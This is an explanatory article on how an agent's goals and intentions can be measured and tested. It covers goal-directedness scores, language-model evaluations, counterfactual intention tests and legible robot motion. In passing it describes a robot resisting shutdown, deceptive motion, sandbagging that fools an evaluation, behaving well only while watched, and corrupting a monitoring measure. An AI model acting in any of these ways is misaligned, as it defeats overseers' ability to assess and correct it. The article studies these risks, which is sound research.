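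The method also needs a log of what each user wanted and whether each session satisfied each goal on the list, so it can't discover goals that nobody has recorded. The formula gives every goal equal weight, so the averages have to be corrected if some requests are much more common than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the floor should be used only to monitor a system, not to train it, because a system rewarded for a measurement of its own behaviour has a reason to corrupt that measurement.

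### From the average to a particular agent

All of these results assume that the agent holds one goal from a fixed list throughout a limited period. The calculation leaves out any goal that isn't on the list, and the list can include "never enter the room" only if "never" means "not before the period ends". The onlooker, the agent and any assistant must all see the full state of the world. The result also depends on the onlooker's prior over the goals. If the onlooker already knows that the user of the reliable panel wants red nine times in ten, the lamp can reveal at most 0.469 bits, because that is all the uncertainty there is to remove.

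The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the onlooker knows how the agent would pursue each goal. Suppose an onlooker watching the swapped panel thinks the user is equally likely to trust the labels or to know the wiring. A blue lamp could then mean that a misled user wanted red or that an informed user wanted blue. Goal revelation is therefore zero, although an onlooker who knew what the user believed would learn the goal for certain.

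*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how an agent's behaviour can reveal its model of the world if its goals are known. It reports a proof by Richens, Everitt and Abel that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an algorithm can extract from its policy. On the swapped panel, for example, someone who sees a user press red and knows that they want the red lamp can infer that they trust the labels. But behaviour can't reveal both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

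Observing an agent for longer doesn't necessarily reveal its goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine what an agent wants and how it plans. For instance, an agent that wants the blue lamp and always takes the best action behaves exactly like one that wants the red lamp and always takes the worst. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs an assumption about how the agent's behaviour relates to its preferences, which can't come from observation alone.

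Programs that infer an agent's goal rely on assumptions about the agent. The method in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) learns from simulations that include the agents' true goals, desires and beliefs, then infers them from new trajectories. It chooses from predefined options for each and assumes that agents take a nearly shortest path to a single goal. The method depends on a link between intention and behaviour, which an agent would break by deliberately taking misleading routes.

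Heitzig and Potham left people's actual goals out of individual power partly because those goals change and may be impossible to identify. Goal revelation does take the actual goal into account, but it averages over all the goals the agent might have. On the panel with the worn contact, if the lamp is blue, the user certainly wanted blue, and if it is red, there is a one-in-three chance that they wanted blue. Goal revelation is 0.311 bits in either case. Empowerment and individual power are also the same whichever lamp this user wants, so none of the three measures can be used to identify a particular agent's goal.

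## How can an agent's intention be defined and tested?

An agent can have either power or intention without the other. The user of the reliable panel can light the blue lamp even if they never want to. Someone at the fixed panel may press the blue button because they want the blue lamp, although no button will light it. To identify an agent's goals, researchers have asked how well a supposed goal predicts what the agent does, and whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been certain anyway.

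### Predicting an agent's actions from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to something if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. One first writes the supposed goal as a utility function. An agent with that goal might be skilled or clumsy, so for each level of expected utility the agent could reach, one finds the most random policy that reaches it. Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. Each of these policies serves as a model of the agent, and the score comes from the model that best predicts the agent's actual choices:

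goal-directedness = max over models *m* of the average of [log₂ m(action | situation) − log₂(1/number of actions)]

The second logarithm is the score for giving every action the same probability, so the difference is the improvement over chance. If the agent makes several choices, their scores add up.

If the goal is to light the red lamp and a user of the reliable panel always presses red, the model with the highest expected utility also always presses red. It predicts every press with probability 1 and scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If the user presses red only four times in five, the best model presses red with probability 0.8, and the score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.278 bits. On the fixed panel, every policy lights the red lamp every time, so the most random policy that does so is a coin toss. It predicts presses no better than chance, so the score is zero.

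| Panel and user | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-directedness towards a red lamp (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, always presses red | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable, always presses red | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable, presses red 80% of the time | 1 | 0.278 |
| Reliable, tosses a coin | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy, always presses red | 0.531 | 1 |
| Random, always presses red | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped, always presses red | 1 | 1 |

The measure uses predictions of the agent's actions rather than of the world. The score is zero on the fixed panel, even though anyone can predict its lamp. On the noisy panel the lamp is uncertain, but the score is as high as on the reliable panel because the user makes the choice that someone who wanted a red lamp would make. The score would still be 1 bit if pressing red instead of blue raised the chance of a red lamp only from 49% to 51%.

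The last row looks wrong because this user always gets the blue lamp. MacDermott and colleagues give the same score to an agent that reliably avoids an outcome as to one that reliably achieves it, since neither is likely to happen by accident. They mention that the score could be made negative for an agent that does worse than chance, which would give −1 bit for the red lamp and +1 bit for the blue one. But if this user trusts the labels, they wanted the red lamp. The calculation uses the panel's real wiring, so a user with a false belief about the wiring would be scored as if they had the opposite goal.

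A user might also press red out of habit, or because that button is nearer. A test can separate habits from goals only if the situation varies. In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and chooses which way to go. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time and scores zero for wanting it. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

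### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at one end of the top row and has to reach the other end without stepping onto the cliff between them. Three times in ten, wind blows it an extra square towards the cliff. The paper uses natural logarithms here, so each unit in its results equals 1.44 bits.

An agent that played perfectly scored 37.8 for the game's own reward. One that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, and the score fell almost to zero as random moves became more common. The initial drop was probably steep because these agents moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas the models make fewer mistakes where mistakes do more harm.

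The experimenters also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained each agent's behaviour. The best one it found scored 26.1 for the agent that moved at random a tenth of the time and 34.3 for the perfect agent. The second score is lower than that of the game's own reward, which shows that the search can miss the best explanation. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the best possible score.

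They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The perfect agent's score for the game's reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 with three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, because many policies would succeed. But the score for the best utility function the network found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares.

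### Several goals, one behaviour

The agent by the cliff behaved as though it wanted only the nearest squares, although its reward counted all the target squares equally. The same ambiguity arises on the panel. If the red button on the reliable panel also rings a bell that wakes the neighbour, a user who always presses red scores 1 bit for wanting the red lamp and 1 bit for wanting the neighbour awake. We can't tell from the score whether the user wanted the red lamp, the neighbour awake, or both.

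The measure also fails to separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, as long as every possible utility function over each outcome is allowed. If the red lamp is a signal for a friend to come in, the user scores at least as high for the lamp as for the friend coming in. At the extreme, any agent that always takes the same action in a given situation gets the maximum score for having those actions as its goal. Anyone using the measure therefore has to decide in advance which variables a goal may concern.

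Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think such choices prevent goal-directedness from being measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so, like the person pressing blue at the fixed panel, it scores zero however hard it searches. In their last example, two mice are after the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and modelling what each believes about the other quickly becomes impractical.

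These cases show that a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the score as the *evidence* that a chosen set of variables provides, and note that it will be misleadingly low if that set omits the variable the agent cares about.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A clumsy user who tries hard to light the red lamp gets a lower score than a skilled user who hardly cares. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its own ability an agent uses:

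goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% each time. The experimenters first test how well the model can measure by asking it for the height of a single block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6.

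The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all since superseded, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than it could have. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task.

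A model may score low even if it has a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which competes with careful measuring. A high score can also mislead, because the method assumes that models do their best on the small tasks. A model that held back equally on the small and large tasks could appear fully goal-directed.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of unrequested goals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers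 suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Successful runs through the locked door fit the goals "reach the exit" and "collect the key, then reach the exit" equally well, but runs without the door can distinguish between them.

### Would the agent have done it anyway?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses a goal to explain a whole pattern of behaviour. Intention concerns the reasons for a particular act, which may have effects the agent foresees but doesn't want. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome.

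This test treats the lamp differently from the bell that wakes the neighbour. Suppose the user values lighting the red lamp at 5 points and cares about nothing else. Pressing the red button is worth 5 and pressing the blue one is worth 0. If the red lamp were going to light anyway, pressing blue would also be worth 5, and the user would have no reason to prefer red. The user therefore intends to light the red lamp. If the neighbour were going to wake up anyway, pressing blue would still be worth 0 and the user would still press red. Waking the neighbour is therefore a side effect, even if the user knows it will happen.

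When an agent has more than one reason to act, the test needs an extra step. Ward and colleagues build on the definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In an example from that paper, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. In one version, Rufus's death is worth 100 points to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. In the other, each death is worth 50 points. Going to jail would lose him 200 points. If the chance of jail is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 points in both versions. The table shows what *not* planting it would be worth if some of the deaths were certain anyway.

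| Certain anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither death | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

The intended outcomes are the smallest set that, once certain, makes not planting the bomb worth at least 80. In the first version Rufus's death is enough. Making both deaths certain would stop Louis too, but Sibella's adds nothing, so it is a side effect. In the second version neither death is enough alone, so he intends both. Ward and colleagues write the condition as

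expected utility of what the agent did ≤ expected utility of an alternative, with the intended outcomes held fixed

and require that no smaller set of outcomes would do.

Calling Sibella's death a side effect doesn't excuse Louis. Ward and colleagues note that the law also includes indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately, based on how much the act raised the probability of the harm and how much the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

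By the same test, an agent intends the steps needed to reach its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. If it were certain to stay on anyway, it would not resist, so it intends to stay on, even though it values only the coffee. An agent can therefore intend to gain power without valuing power for its own sake.

### Beliefs, alternatives and the choice of variables

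The definition uses the agent's own beliefs about the world, so a user of the swapped panel who trusts the labels intends to light the red lamp. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it can't influence. Someone who thinks the fixed panel works can press blue intending to light the blue lamp, but someone who knows the wiring can want the lamp to light without being able to intend it.

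Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lacks this property. It says that an agent intends the best result it considers possible for a variable it wants to affect. Ward and colleagues test the definition on a video app that earns a reward whenever its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward, but the app can't cause this. The earlier definition implies that the app intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. The newer one implies that the app intends the user to watch in exactly the cases where its choice of video determines whether they do.

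The result also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays well (5 points) and impresses his girlfriend (3 points), minus 1 point for the effort of working. If the alternative is staying at home, he intends both the money and the impression, because staying at home would be at least as good as the job only if it gave him both. If the alternative is a job with the same pay that pleases his parents (2 points) instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have the money either way.

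Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on how the model divides up events. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision, because it stops the trolley, but not the death. If the model has one variable for both, they intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using the single variable for someone who can't even imagine the man surviving, which makes the choice of variables another question about what the agent believes.

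### Testing intention by changing the situation

For agents whose utilities and beliefs are unknown, Ward and colleagues propose testing intention by making the outcome certain and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent would choose the best policy after every possible change and would give up an option only for a strictly better one. The second condition deals with indifference. If the electrician makes the red lamp light whatever happens, a user who wanted it lit no longer has a reason to press red, but has no reason to stop either.

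The paper applies the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. Another agent had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. The two agents would have looked the same in levels with the coin at the far right.

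Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help.

Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may have refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing a prompt so that the outcome is already secured can also change the model's beliefs or priorities, and a few such exchanges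 aren't enough to tell which happened.

To find out how their maze-solving model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction got about 70% of squares right and usually put the exit within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one, so many apparent mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation.

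That figure needs some caution because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match a blurred map by chance. Overall, the real maze explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did, but the reconstruction did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the exit. When they altered the activity in single layers at the places where they had read the map, the model's behavior did not change. They therefore haven't shown that the model acts because of the map they found.

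### Motion that shows its purpose

An agent can also make its intention easier to infer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion, which an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal quickly. When a robot reaches for one of two objects close together, the predictable path is a straight line, while the legible path curves away from the other object.

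They model the observer with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) is proportional to P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The observer expects efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less probable as the effort it takes rises. Suppose a green and a red object are equally likely targets, and count only the easiest way to complete each path. If the hand sets off straight towards the green object, it adds no effort to reaching green and 1 unit to reaching red, so the odds on green are e¹ to 1, a probability of 73%. If it swings wide, it might add 1 unit for green and 3 for red. The odds on green are then e² to 1, a probability of 88%, so the less efficient movement makes the target clearer.

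Both paths end at the green object, so goal revelation would be the same for each, but legibility is higher for a path that makes the goal clear early. Experiments in Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that when the robot's motion was exaggerated beyond a certain point, people became confused and less confident that they knew what it was doing.

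Legible motion helps only if the agent wants its goal to be known. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception. A robot that can predict what an observer will infer from its path can also choose a path that suggests the wrong goal.

### Did the user mean to wake the neighbour?

A user has pressed red, lit the red lamp and woken the neighbour. Neither their empowerment nor their optimisation power shows whether they meant to wake the neighbour. That depends first on whether they knew about the bell. If they didn't, they woke the neighbour by accident.

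If they had, their other options matter. Suppose a silent switch beside the panel also lights the red lamp. A user who knew about the switch, found it just as easy to use and still chose the noisy button probably wanted the noise. Without such a switch, choosing the button doesn't show whether the user wanted the noise.

One could then wait until the neighbour was already awake and see which control the user chose. A user who had wanted to wake the neighbour would no longer have a reason to prefer the noisy button. But a user who suspected a test might choose the silent switch whenever anyone was watching. Arghal and colleagues similarly argue for looking inside AI systems as well as at their behaviour, because a system with the wrong goals could behave well as long as doing so served those goals.
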